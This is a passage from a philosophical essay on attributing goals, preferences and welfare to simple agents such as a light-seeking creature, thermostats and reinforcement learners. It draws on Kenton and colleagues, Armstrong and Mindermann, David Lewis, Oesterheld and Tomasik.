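Kenton and colleagues require only that an agent would adapt if it found out that its actions now had different effects, not that it has learned in the past. Their method also identifies what an agent values for its own sake. Suppose the mouse on the ice always heads for the right-hand square, where the cheese usually is. The experimenter then hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, and changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides to the side opposite the one it heads for. If the mouse wants only cheese, it has no reason to adapt to the ice, because its position no longer affects its chances of getting any. If it values being in the right-hand square for its own sake, it should start heading left. So we can test whether an agent values something for its own sake by removing that thing's effects and checking whether the agent still adapts when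 the way to get it changes.

A fixed policy fails this test for every possible goal. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so we often need to include that process in the system we study, as they do with the thermostat and its designers. They don't conclude that a fixed policy's apparent purpose is an illusion.

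That is a sensible way to explain why thermostats keep rooms warm, but the goal we find may be the designers'. If warm rooms no longer made anyone comfortable or earned the manufacturer money, the designers would stop adjusting thermostats to keep rooms warm. By Kenton and colleagues' test, then, warmth was only a means.

Evolution raises the same difficulty. If female hoverflies flew faster, selection would presumably favour males with a different turning rule. But if meetings never led to offspring, selection would no longer adjust the rule to bring them about. The goal of the hoverfly and its evolution taken together would therefore be offspring, which was also every organism's goal when we treated natural selection as the chooser.

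The results also depend on how we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if we leave the cheese out of the model, the test will identify the mouse's position as what the mouse values. They also analyse a learning system made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A simple model of this system has one agent, but a more detailed model has two, because the actor's goal is to follow the critic's advice and the critic's goal is to give accurate advice.

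MacDermott and colleagues add a more basic objection. We can draw essentially the same causal model with or without separate variables for its rules, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse decides. Kenton and colleagues' method finds an agent only in the version with those variables. So even with a learner, we have to make some choices about how to describe the situation before we can use the experiments to work out what the learner wants.

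### Preferences as internal rankings

We could instead look inside the system for its preferences. Spurrett uses "preferences" for internal states that represent the current value of an action or situation to an organism. An animal may have to choose between drinking where there are predators and eating somewhere safe, and a common scale of value would help it choose efficiently. Spurrett describes these states as sub-personal, meaning they belong to processes inside the animal and needn't be conscious or take part in deliberation.

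By this standard, an agent can behave as if it ranked outcomes without having preferences. A sensor triggers a car's air bag in a crash, but nothing in the car compares inflating the bag with doing something else. Some sea slugs will eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if they didn't release a hormone that stops them from feeding while they lay. The slug doesn't represent eating its eggs as having a low value, since laying just suppresses feeding. An observer might still conclude from this behaviour that the slug values its eggs more than a meal.

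Monkeys provide much better evidence of a ranking. Spurrett describes experiments in which monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two targets. Before a monkey moved its eyes, activity in the brain circuits that control eye movements varied with how much juice the animal could expect from each target.

Spurrett thinks that an animal can have preferences without learning. Evolution could in principle produce an animal that ranked its options but never learned anything, although he doesn't know whether any exist. Reward-based learning, however, requires preferences, because the animal has to compare the reward it expected with the one it got. Bees, crabs and cephalopods can all learn this way, so by his standard they all have preferences.

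The representation requirement seems better than the learning requirement for deciding which fixed agents have preferences. It depends on how the agent works now, so identical agents always get the same answer. But it may not show what the preferences are for, since, as Spurrett notes, an animal can represent the value of an action without representing a goal.

Suppose a frog's brain gave snapping a value of 0.8 and waiting a value of 0.3 whenever a dark speck passed. We would know that the frog preferred snapping, but not whether it wanted flies or specks. Similarly, if we switched off learning in the robot from the earlier example, it would keep a value of 5 for plugging itself in and 2.25 for going to the kitchen. We could not tell from these values whether it wanted electricity, the feel of the plug in the socket, or something else that happens at the same time.

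Real rankings may also fail to give us a single utility function. Spurrett expects them to be spread around the brain, incomplete, and sometimes in conflict. For example, an animal might compare foods in detail but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passed some threshold, without comparing the value of the food with the risk.

### A planner with a false model of the world

An agent that explicitly represents the outcomes it wants may still have this problem. In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Wei Dai imagined replacing the original robot with a planner that behaves the same way. The planner models the world as a two-dimensional grid of coloured cells. It always predicts that shooting at a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and its utility function assigns a negative value to blue cells. Wei Dai asked what this robot "actually wants", given that the world isn't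 really a grid of coloured cells.

Because the planner has an explicit goal, we can establish from its program that it doesn't value shooting for its own sake, without choosing a reference environment. We couldn't establish this from the original robot. Suppose the planner's grid contains three blue cells, each with a value of −1. It predicts a total of −2 if it shoots one and −3 if it does nothing, so it shoots. If an engineer changed the model to predict that shooting had no effect, both totals would be −3, and the planner would have no reason to shoot.

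It is harder to say what the blue cells stand for. In Wei Dai's description, the planner assigns values to the cells themselves, and breaking a camera wouldn't change their colour. One commenter suggested that the robot wants to see less blue, so altering its camera would work as well as shooting. Another thought that with a good enough model, the robot would find a mirror and destroy its own camera, but this doesn't follow from the description. A robot that assigned values to its future camera images might well destroy its camera, but it would have a different utility function.

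One commenter made the more plausible suggestion that the robot wants to take whatever action leaves the fewest blue cells according to its current model, but added that this rule probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. Someone else suggested ignoring the robot's model and looking at how its actions depend on their real effects. If they didn't depend on those effects in any sensible way, we could say that the robot was optimising a world other than ours. This resembles Kenton and colleagues' test, which the planner would fail because it would keep shooting at a hologram no matter how many times this had no effect.

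Someone with a false model can still want things in the real world. People wanted solid tables long before they knew that tables were made of atoms, and atomic physics didn't show that they had been wrong to think they wanted them. We can usually find something real that is close enough to what a person had in mind.

For the planner, a blue cell might correspond to a blue object or to blue light reaching the camera. These usually occur together, but a hologram can produce the light without the object. To choose between the two interpretations, we have to decide in which conditions the model is supposed to be accurate, which means choosing a reference environment. We therefore still need a reference environment when the goal is explicit, but it has less to determine. We already know that the planner wants fewer of whatever its blue cells represent, which is more than we know about the light-seeking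 creature.

Another commenter thought that what the robot really wants doesn't matter, because the robot doesn't care, whereas humans do and we can ask them. If shown a strange new picture of the world, a person might answer that they would defer to a wiser version of themselves. Someone replied by imagining a robot that gives a long, thoughtful answer of this kind and then goes back to shooting blue things. Such an answer would be poor evidence of the robot's preferences, because nothing connects it to what the robot does.

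### Agents that have stopped learning

Suppose an injury leaves a woman unable to learn anything that lasts. She still drinks when she is thirsty and protests when somebody takes her glass away. If only learners had preferences, we would have to say that she no longer wanted the water, which is very hard to believe.

She might still pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because she could leave the water alone if someone told her it was salty, even though she would forget the warning an hour later. To make her more like the light-seeking creature, we would have to suppose she reached for the glass whatever anyone told her. It would then be less obvious that her reaching expressed a preference, but she might still feel thirsty and be relieved to drink. So the example clearly refutes the claim that preferences require lasting learning, but not the claim that they require some ability to respond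 to consequences.

Butlin avoids this objection by looking at how an agent came to behave as it does. Engineers often train a system by reinforcement learning and then switch its learning off. He argues that the system is still an agent, because learning of the right kind still explains its outputs. On his view, a system becomes an agent gradually as it learns. Some agents that no longer learn can therefore have goals.

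Copies are more difficult. If engineers loaded the trained system onto a thousand new machines, none of those machines would have learned anything, but the original learning would still explain what they did. Butlin's reasoning therefore seems to make them agents too. But he denies that a system is an agent if engineers trained it only by showing it what the original does in each situation. Such a mimic may behave exactly like the original, but its training didn't depend on the results of its actions.

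This distinction is hard to maintain. Information about consequences reached the copies through the original's parameters and the mimic through the original's behaviour. The mimic might even end up with the same parameters as the copies by coincidence, and then no examination of the machines could tell them apart. Butlin accepts that history can make this much difference. He also thinks Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

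The table shows how the three criteria apply to these cases.

| System | Would adapt now | Learned from the effects of its actions | Ranks its options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird learning to eat red pellets | yes | yes | yes |
| Woman who can't form lasting memories | yes, if told | yes | yes |
| Q-learning robot with its learning switched off | no | yes | yes |
| Mimic of that robot | no | no | depends on its design |
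| Wei Dai's planner | no | no | yes |
| Thermostat | no | no | no |

Another hard case is a network that plays Go brilliantly without looking ahead. One such network could learn by playing against itself, with a reward for winning, and a second could learn to copy the first one's moves. We could predict equally well that either would beat us. But if we changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, both would keep making moves that gain territory, so neither passes Kenton and colleagues' test.

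Butlin's criterion separates the two players, and this affects what counts as a mistake for each. If both play the same losing move, the self-taught network fails by the standard of its own training, while its mimic does exactly what its training rewarded. This difference in their histories seems a weak reason to say that only one of them wants to win, since they would play every possible game the same way.

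The historical view also needs a reference environment when an agent has stopped learning, and it uses the one in which the agent learned. This makes it easier to apply than the evolutionary view, because engineers often have records of how they trained a system, and there are none of how a frog's ancestors lived. But the goal can remain just as uncertain, as it did for the network trained on the original CoinRun levels.

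## Whether a context-relative utility needs a further context

Every view that gives the light-seeking creature a goal needs an environment in which to judge it, and no one has shown that any one choice of environment is the only correct one. We could stop looking for a single answer and use context-relative utilities, which we attribute to an agent only relative to a stated environment. If our priors favour open sky, for example, we could say that the creature wants open sky relative to the moonlit field and nearness to light relative to the lamp room.

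The objection to context-relative utility is that it only postpones the problem. If we say that agent a has utility u relative to environment E, something still has to determine E, the boundary of a, the rationality model, and the measure of simplicity that sets the priors. Call these four things the context. If the right context depends on a further context, something has to determine that one too, and so on.

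This objection combines three complaints. The first is that the chain of contexts never ends, so the creature never has a definite utility. The second is that the chain ends at an arbitrary point. The third is that it ends with the observer, so a claim about what the creature wants is really about the person describing it. A reply can answer one complaint and not the others. For example, a rule of always using the moonlit field would end the chain, but arbitrarily.

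### One policy, many pairs of planner and reward

The choice of rationality model matters as much as the choice of environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suppose that an observer already knows an agent's whole policy and its environment. They divide the agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair fits the policy π if

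p(R) = π

Every reward function fits every policy, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π. Here are three pairs that all lead the creature out under the open sky in the moonlit field:

| What the planner does | Reward for open sky | Reward for the bushes |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Ignores rewards and moves towards light | 0 | 0 |

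The creature in the top row likes the sky and is good at getting there. The one in the middle row hates the sky but always does what is worst by its own standards. They act alike because the outcome with the highest u has the lowest −u.

Changing the environment doesn't help us tell these two apart. In the lamp room, both would head for the dark side, which leads to the sky. The real light-seeker heads for the lamp, and that behavior is equally strong evidence against both. We still have to choose a rationality model, however well we choose the reference environment.

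The formal methods in earlier sections make this choice by assumption. In the example based on Oesterheld's formula, the chooser picked the better creature nine times in ten. If it picked the worse one nine times in ten, the probability that the creature in the lamp room wants open sky would rise from 0.08 to 0.88. Orseau and colleagues average over error rates, including those of agents that always make mistakes. Suppose their triangle wanted the red balloon and had only two possible moves at each step, one of them the best for reaching it. Ten mistakes in a row would then be just as probable as ten best moves. We could exclude error rates above one half, but nothing we observe about the triangle justifies doing so.

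Simplicity doesn't single out the right pair of planner and reward function either. No pair can be much simpler than the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. But given a description of the policy, it takes only a few more bits to describe a planner that ignores all rewards and follows that policy. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, a pair with this planner might take 1,010. A pair that seems reasonable to us might take 1,300, and its negative, with both the planner and the rewards reversed, perhaps 1,305. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs, but the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy.

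They prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible, and that reversing a pair hardly changes its length, as long as the programming language can express these operations briefly. They argue, but don't prove, that a reasonable description of a human being is longer, because it would have to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they were willing to pay for goods, and a full description would have to include the size of this effect for chocolate and for wine separately.

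This part of the argument is weaker for the light-seeking creature, which has no such quirks. "It wants open sky and is good at getting there" may be about as short as "it moves towards light", so which is shorter could depend on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational, so they must already share some of the assumptions.

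### Beliefs that make up for odd desires

Two perfectly competent agents can also act alike for opposite reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob. Only four tens would beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to lose this hand to flatter Bob, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens.

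We might find out by examining how Alice makes her decision. Her program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. But examining the program helps only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance. To know what it represents, we have to decide when it is supposed to be accurate, as we did for the planner with the grid of coloured cells.

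The philosopher David Lewis gives a general version of this problem in *New Work*. If an agent receives the same evidence and behaves in the same way in two possible worlds, we can swap the probabilities and values we think the agent assigns to those worlds, and our interpretation will fit its behaviour as well as before.

Suppose the creature can't perceive whether a light comes from the moon or from a distant fire. On one interpretation, it thinks the light is moonlight with probability 0.9, and gives a value of 1 to approaching moonlight and 0 to approaching firelight. On another, it thinks the light is firelight with probability 0.9, with the two values swapped. Moving towards the light has an expected value of 0.9 on both interpretations.

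### Letting the observer's purpose decide

Dennett treated how best to describe the two-bitser's state as a practical question. Orseau and colleagues similarly hold that whether to call a system an agent depends on the observer's prior knowledge and on how efficiently the observer can use each kind of explanation. On this view, we can stop choosing contexts once our predictions are good enough for our purposes.

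A gardener who wants to know where the creature will be at midnight can use any of the three pairs in the table, because all three give the same prediction. The choice matters no more to the gardener than the choice between miles and kilometres. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about two scientific theories that always make identical predictions. One may seem more plausible at the start, but no data can change their relative probability, and we can use either to make predictions.

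This reply accepts that the chain ends with the observer. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes the philosopher Robert Williams's objection that if what one agent believes depends on an observer's projects and beliefs, then the observer's own projects and beliefs must depend on someone else's, which leads to "a morass of circularities".

We can avoid the circularity if the creature's goal depends on the gardener's purposes but the gardener's purposes don't depend on anyone else's. Something other than an observer must then determine what the gardener wants, and we would need a reason why nothing similar could determine what the creature wants. One possible reason is that the gardener has experiences and the creature may not.

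*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* also considers how a human being should interpret a lion. If their interests differ, the correct interpretation should surely follow the lion's. This seems right, but it doesn't help with the light-seeking creature, because its interests are what we are trying to discover.

### Stopping at an objective fact

We could instead end the chain at a fact that doesn't depend on any observer, such as an animal's history of selection. But this choice may still be arbitrary. We can learn from the history which environments shaped the animal's behaviour, but not that those environments are the ones that fix its utility function. The history may also leave several past environments to choose from.

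Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal for human beings. Behaviour that looks irrational today might have been the best use of a limited brain in ancestral environments, so we could use those environments to work out what planner people have. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they firmly reject its assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

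Lewis suggests a different objective fact, that some properties are more natural than others. In an example from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness*, negative charge is a far more natural property than one shared by everything that has negative charge or belongs to a spoon. Lewis thinks that, other things being equal, a correct interpretation will attribute beliefs and desires about fairly natural properties. So we should say that somebody wants a long life, rather than that they want a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks.

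Natural properties could also help select other parts of the context. Without some restriction on vocabulary, we can shorten any theory to "everything is F" by inventing a predicate F that applies to everything in exactly those worlds where the theory is true. Lewis's solution is to compare theories only in a vocabulary whose basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. The same restriction would also limit the choice of programming language.

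To show how natural properties mark boundaries, he compares a cat called Bruce with the cat-shaped chunk of matter always a few steps behind him. Density and chemical composition change abruptly where Bruce ends, but not where the chunk ends. This is a good reason not to treat the chunk as an agent, but it is less useful for deciding whether the thermostat includes the boiler, since both have clear edges.

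Lewis also answers the objection that the chain never ends. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that we can't fix what our words refer to by stating a rule, because the rule's own words also need interpreting. Lewis replies that our words do have fairly definite meanings, so there must be some constraint that we didn't create by stating it. By the same reasoning, a context could determine what an agent wants without anyone having selected that context.

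In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) separates the question of how physical facts determine what someone believes and desires from the question of how we could find out. Likewise, the facts may determine an answer even if we run out of reasons for choosing a context. This seems the best reply to the complaint that the chain of contexts never ends, but it doesn't show that the facts do determine an answer for the light-seeking creature.

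Naturalness can't distinguish loving the sky from hating it, because both concern the same property. Lewis rules out the sky-hater with another principle, that a person's beliefs and desires should provide good reasons for what they do. He regards this as part of the common-sense theory that gives the words "belief" and "desire" their meaning. It does seem wrong to use "hatred of the sky" for a state that always leads a creature to the sky. But this principle doesn't specify how many mistakes an agent can make before we should attribute a different goal to it.

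Naturalness also gives no easy way to choose between open sky and nearness to light. Even everyday ideas are rarely natural in the physicist's sense. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* cites Noam Chomsky's observation that we call what is in the sea "water", but not what is in a teacup, although the sea contains far more besides H₂O. In a vocabulary limited to properties such as mass and charge, "open sky" would take an enormously long description. "More light at the sensor" might take a much shorter one, so using this vocabulary could favour proximal goals.

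One could still object that naturalness is an arbitrary place to stop. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* describes Lewis's distinction between natural and other properties as more or less primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains it. Lewis would reply that to have a desire is for the best interpretation of you to assign you that desire, and that naturalness is part of what makes an interpretation the best.

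Lewis was confident that this approach would give definite answers. If someone proved that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations of a person, Lewis would conclude that we had missed a constraint. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the opposing view, associated with W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that there can never be a single correct way to work out what someone means and believes. Lewis's confidence is more appealing when the thing being interpreted is a person than when it is a thermostat, because his constraints come from our common-sense theory of persons, and hardly any of that theory applies to a thermostat.

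### Agreement and averaging

Lewis later added that the right interpretation of an individual depends on others of its kind. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he gives the example of a mass-produced calculator model in which a certain physical state stores the number 6099241494. One calculator has a defect that gives the state a different role. Lewis thinks the state still stores that number in the defective calculator, because it does so in others of the same model.

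By this standard, a creature in a lamp room could want open sky because most creatures of its kind live in fields. But it might belong to a smaller population that has always lived indoors, and Lewis admits that it can be unclear which kind should count. If the best interpretations conflict, he says, we can keep only what they have in common or, more daringly, accept everything found in any of them.

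If we keep only the preferences that all reasonable contexts agree on, we get a partial ranking. Suppose that in one reasonable context the creature's ranking, from best to worst, is open sky, nearness to light, darkness, and that in another the first two are swapped. We could still say that the creature prefers both to darkness, but not which of the two it prefers. This avoids selecting a single context, but we still have to decide which contexts are reasonable. If we allow a planner that always picks the worst option, we can reverse every ranking, and no preference is common to all the contexts. Allowing every strange environment may leave only the trivial preference for moving towards whatever registers as light.

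Accepting every interpretation would mean saying that the creature prefers the sky to the light and also the light to the sky. That may fairly describe a conflict between interpretations, but no one could use it to decide which of the two to give the creature.

Averaging does provide a complete ranking. If each context c has a weight w(c), we can define the creature's utility for a history h as

U(h) = Σ w(c) × u_c(h)

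where u_c is the utility function that we attribute to it in context c. The result depends on the units as well as the weights. Suppose the field has a weight of 0.6 and gives the sky a value of 1 and the lamp 0, while the lamp room has a weight of 0.4 and gives the opposite values. The sky then wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If we double the lamp room's values, which doesn't change the preferences they represent, the lamp wins by 0.8 to 0.6.

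Oesterheld similarly averages over the utility functions that a structure might have, weighting each by its posterior probability. He adds up the results for every possible structure, so he doesn't have to choose the agent's boundary. A thermostat with its boiler and the thermostat alone would both count. But the probabilities are subjective, so his ethical principle still depends on whoever chooses them.

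We could also average over different opinions about the weights, then over opinions about how to weight those opinions, and so on. An endless chain like this can still converge to a definite answer. Suppose we think the field's weight should be between 0.2 and 0.9. We mix these two extremes, giving each a share of at least 0.3, so the weight must now be between 0.41 and 0.69. Mixing the new extremes in the same way narrows the range to between 0.494 and 0.606, and as we repeat this, the weight approaches 0.55.

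With that weight, open sky and nearness to light are equally probable goals, at 0.45 each, given the original priors and the choice between a light-seeker and a dark-seeker. But if we had begun with limits of 0.1 and 0.8, the weight would have approached 0.45, and the probability would be 0.08 for open sky and 0.75 for nearness to light. The chain gives a definite answer in both cases, but the answer depends on the limits we start with.

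### Velocity and frames of reference

Perhaps we never needed to remove the context. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train passing a platform at 30 metres per second. She is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Neither is her real velocity, but people on other trains can agree with both figures, and we don't need a further frame of reference to make sense of them.

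We could treat utility in the same way, as part of a three-place relation between an agent, a utility function and a context. Once we specify the field, the priors, the boundary and the rationality model, arithmetic gives open sky a probability of 0.47. The statement needs no further context, because it already includes everything the calculation uses. We need another context only if we drop part of this one and ask what the creature wants without qualification.

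But there is an important difference between velocity and utility. At everyday speeds, we can convert velocities with the simple rule

v′ = v − w

where v is an object's velocity in one frame, w is the velocity of the second frame relative to the first, and v′ is the object's velocity in the second frame. The rule needs no other information about the object, so it works equally well for a passenger and a suitcase.

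No such rule can work for utilities in general. A creature that always moves away from bushes would go to the same places as the light-seeker in the moonlit field, so our calculation would assign both creatures the same goals. But in the lamp room, with a bush beside the lamp, the light-seeker would still go to the lamp, while the bush-avoider would go to the dark side and out to the sky.

| Goal | Both creatures, field | Light-seeker, lamp room | Bush-avoider, lamp room |
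|---|---|---|---|
| Open sky | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Nearness to light | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Touching a hot surface | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

A conversion rule would start from the same figures and the same two environments for both creatures, so it would give the same answer for both and be wrong about at least one. To get the right answer for each creature, we have to go back to its policy and repeat the whole calculation for the lamp room.

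The policy determines the utility we attribute in each context, but the utility in one context doesn't determine the policy. Utilities are like shadows in this respect. A ball and an upright cylinder can both cast a round shadow when the light is overhead, but when the light comes from the side, the cylinder's shadow is a rectangle while the ball's is still round. If we have the object, we can work out its shadow from any direction, but we can't work out one shadow from another.

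Conversion is possible when one environment is a relabelled copy of another. In the corridor example, swapping the red and blue balloons changed the triangle's goal from red to blue. Conversion works if, apart from the labels, every policy leads to the same history in both environments and the priors over goals are the same. The field and the lamp room don't meet these conditions.

### Prediction and ethics

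The three-place relation is sufficient for prediction, because the question determines which context to use. To predict how hard the passenger would hit a signal post, we need her velocity relative to the post, and to predict what the creature will do tonight, we need the environment it will be in tonight. The observer can then choose any rationality model that makes good predictions.

For ethics, these two replies aren't enough. Someone who wants to help the creature must decide whether to carry it outside, under the sky. A pair on which the creature loves the sky and a pair on which it hates the sky predict the same behaviour but call for opposite treatment. We can't rely on caution either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, if any reward function might be the right one, every policy risks a loss at least half as large as the greatest possible loss. In this case, either carrying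 the creature outside or leaving it where it is might be the worst thing we could do. If we tossed a coin to decide, we would expect half the greatest loss whichever goal was right.

A goal's usefulness for prediction also doesn't show that it matters ethically. niplav points out that evolution might be enough like an agent for us to describe it as one, but we don't seem obliged to spend resources on copying and storing large amounts of DNA.

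Agreement between reasonable contexts can provide some ethical guidance. If all of them rank the sky above darkness, we have a reason not to shut the creature in a dark box. Averaging over contexts or using selection history can give more complete answers, but we would need an ethical argument for the weights, or for caring about what helped the creature's ancestors. Appealing to natural properties can rule out bizarre goals, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining goals matter.

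An ethical answer may therefore have to depend partly on the observer. Tomasik says that how broadly we extend the idea of satisfying preferences "is up to our hearts to decide". He makes a similar point about idealised preferences, meaning what an agent would want if it were wiser and better informed. Different ways of idealising can give different results, but he thinks choosing a plausible one is better than not idealising at all.

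Lewis also relies on the observer's values. He says we should interpret people as desiring what they ought to desire, making allowances for their circumstances. He answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" This is a good answer when we interpret other people, because we can ask what we would want if we had lived their lives. It is much less helpful for a thermostat or the light-seeking creature, since we have little idea what it would mean to want anything in their place.

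## What the choice of environment does to welfare

Anyone deciding whether to carry the light-seeking creature outside needs some measure of how well off it would be in each place. Oesterheld devised his method of inferring goals in order to provide one. Once we have the probability P(u|a) of each utility function u given the agent a, the agent's welfare is

U(a) = Σ P(u|a) × u(h)

where the sum runs over all possible utility functions and h is the actual history of the world. Two environments therefore affect the result. The value u(h) depends on what really happens to the creature, while P(u|a) depends on the reference environment in which we judged its policy.

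Suppose the creature is circling a cool electric lamp. It is near light, but it isn't under the open sky or touching a hot surface. If each goal has a value of 1 when reached and 0 otherwise, only nearness to light contributes, so the creature's welfare equals the probability that nearness to light is its goal. The table compares this with three other situations, using the original priors.

| Where the creature is | Goals it has reached | Goals read from the field | Goals read from the lamp room | Goals read from the mixture |
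|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling a cool lamp | light | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Touching a hot lamp | light, heat | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Outside on a moonless night | sky | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| In the moonlit field | sky, light | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

Within each row, the creature is in the same place and the same things happen to it. Only the reference environment changes, which can raise the creature's welfare at the cool lamp from 0.47 to 0.75.

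The choice of reference environment can also reverse a decision. With the priors that favoured open sky (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10), using the field as the reference gives the creature a welfare of 0.73 outside on a moonless night and 0.21 at the cool lamp, so we should carry it outside. Using the lamp room gives 0.21 outside and 0.53 at the lamp, so we should leave it where it is. Moving a million creatures would produce a total gain of about 520,000 if the field is the right reference and a total loss of about 320,000 if the lamp room is. Errors about individual creatures might partly cancel out, but an error about the reference environment would affect them all in the same way.

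More worryingly, the creature's welfare rises in every column if we replace the cool lamp with one that burns it. The list of goals includes touching hot surfaces but not staying unhurt, and adding staying unhurt wouldn't help much if we read the creature's goals from the lamp room. Someone who wanted a creature to stay unhurt there would pick a dark-seeker, so the light-seeker's behaviour is evidence against its having that goal. By this method, an animal that keeps injuring itself in the reference environment seems not to mind being hurt.

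Oesterheld calls U(a) an expected utility, but he warns that the name wrongly suggests we are estimating an actual utility, which he thinks doesn't exist. If he is right, a better experiment couldn't decide between the figures of 0.47 and 0.75, because they aren't estimates of an actual utility. He also acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate total welfare, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the total.

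### Reading beliefs from an environment too

Many people think that welfare depends on how things seem to someone, and not on how they really are. Oesterheld later adapted his formula to one such view, attitudinal hedonism, on which happiness is believing that one's preferences are satisfied. The new formula is

H(a) = Σ P(u|a) × E[u(h)|a]

Here E[u(h)|a] replaces the actual value of the history. It is the value we would expect if we knew only what we could infer about the world from the agent's physical state. Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the natural environment. She has read books about it, studied statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, and her brain carries traces of all this. If those traces suggest that the environment is in poor condition, Anna is unhappy according to the formula, even if everything she read was false.

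The formula attributes beliefs to an agent based on the conditions in which its physical state usually occurs. If a brain in Anna's state usually occurs in histories where the forests are shrinking, then Anna believes that they are shrinking. Those conditions can differ from one set of histories to another, so we have to choose an environment a second time to attribute beliefs.

The light-seeking creature at the cool lamp has bright light at its sensor, and its state carries no other information. In the moonlit field, a creature in that state is near light and under the open sky. In the lamp room, it is near light and touching a hot surface. Neither description fits a cool lamp indoors, so the creature has a false belief whichever environment we choose.

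| How we value the history | Goals read from the field | Goals read from the lamp room |
|---|---|---|
| By what actually happens | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| By beliefs read from the field | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| By beliefs read from the lamp room | 0.53 | 0.92 |

If we use the field for both goals and beliefs, the creature is twice as happy as it is well off, because it mistakes the lamp for the night sky. We could instead infer its goals from the conditions in which selection favoured its policy, and its beliefs from the places where such creatures mostly live now. If most of them now live in lamp rooms, its happiness is 0.53. But then breeding thousands more creatures in lamp rooms could make this one less happy without anyone doing anything to it, which is hard to accept.

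The two formulas can also lead to opposite recommendations. If we use the priors that favour open sky and read the creature's goals from the field, it is better off outside on a moonless night than at the lamp. But in the field, a creature whose sensor is dark is usually still under the bushes. So if we also read its beliefs from the field, the creature outside believes it has reached none of its goals, and its happiness is 0, compared with 0.94 at the lamp.

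Oesterheld acknowledges that the second formula has weaknesses, since an agent rarely draws every conclusion its physical state supports. He imagines Bob, who knows the accident statistics and how much he drives, which together imply a 0.01% chance of dying in a crash next year. Bob thinks he is a better driver than most and puts the chance at 0.0001%, so he is happier than the formula implies. The light-seeking creature is a far more extreme case because it draws no conclusions at all, so applying the formula would mean attributing a belief about the sky to something that has only a light sensor.

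We could instead infer beliefs from behaviour, as when we see someone open a box and conclude that they think it contains something they want. This doesn't help with the creature, because many combinations of belief and desire fit its approach to the lamp. Oesterheld also mentions a definition of happiness for reinforcement learners that depends on whether rewards and observations are better than expected. An agent with no expectations would never be happy or unhappy by that definition in any environment.

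### Feelings, desires and choices

Not every theory of welfare needs a reference environment. It helps to separate four things that might make an individual's life go better or worse from its own point of view:

- hedonic states, which are feeling good and feeling bad
- felt desires, such as hunger, craving or fear, which pull attention towards something or away from it
- belief-like preferences, which are judgements that one thing is better than another
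- choice-based preferences, which are what someone voluntarily chooses or would choose

Desire, judgement, pleasure and choice often coincide, but an addict may crave a drug, judge that it would be better to stop, get no pleasure from the next dose and still choose to take it.

If only hedonic states matter, we need to know whether the light-seeking creature feels anything at the lamp and, if so, whether the feeling is pleasant, but not what the creature is after. Its feelings may be even harder to discover than its goal, but they are facts about the creature as it is now. Felt desires are an intermediate case. How strongly a frog feels drawn to a passing speck doesn't depend on any reference environment, but whether swallowing a pellet satisfies the desire may depend on whether the desire is for food or for specks.

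Two farm animals show how far the theories can diverge. *A Scientific Conception of Animal Welfare that Reflects Ethical Concerns* (Fraser, Weary and colleagues, 1997) describes a calf that gets enough milk from a bucket but may still have a strong, frustrated desire to suck. If we read its goal from the ancestral environment, where sucking was the way to get milk, we could say that the calf wants milk and has it, but that seems to miss what is wrong. The paper also describes a pig in polluted air, which may develop lung damage without appearing to notice or mind. The pig lacks something that its ancestors' traits were for, yet it may have no frustrated desire or bad feeling.

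Bucket-fed calves give us a good reason not to use evolutionary history to determine what matters for an animal that has feelings. Selection may have favoured sucking because it brought milk, but it apparently did so by giving calves a desire to suck, and feeding them from a bucket frustrates that desire.

Even hedonic states are difficult to read from behaviour. Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, considers a program that learns to balance a pole on a cart. Its reward is 0 until the pole falls over and −1 when it does. For a program that runs for a fixed time, adding the same large number to every reward makes all the rewards positive without changing which actions are best. It would be absurd if this addition turned suffering into happiness. Tomasik thinks the difference between good and bad experiences may have to do with seeking and avoiding,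 but he admits that the program could equally be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one.

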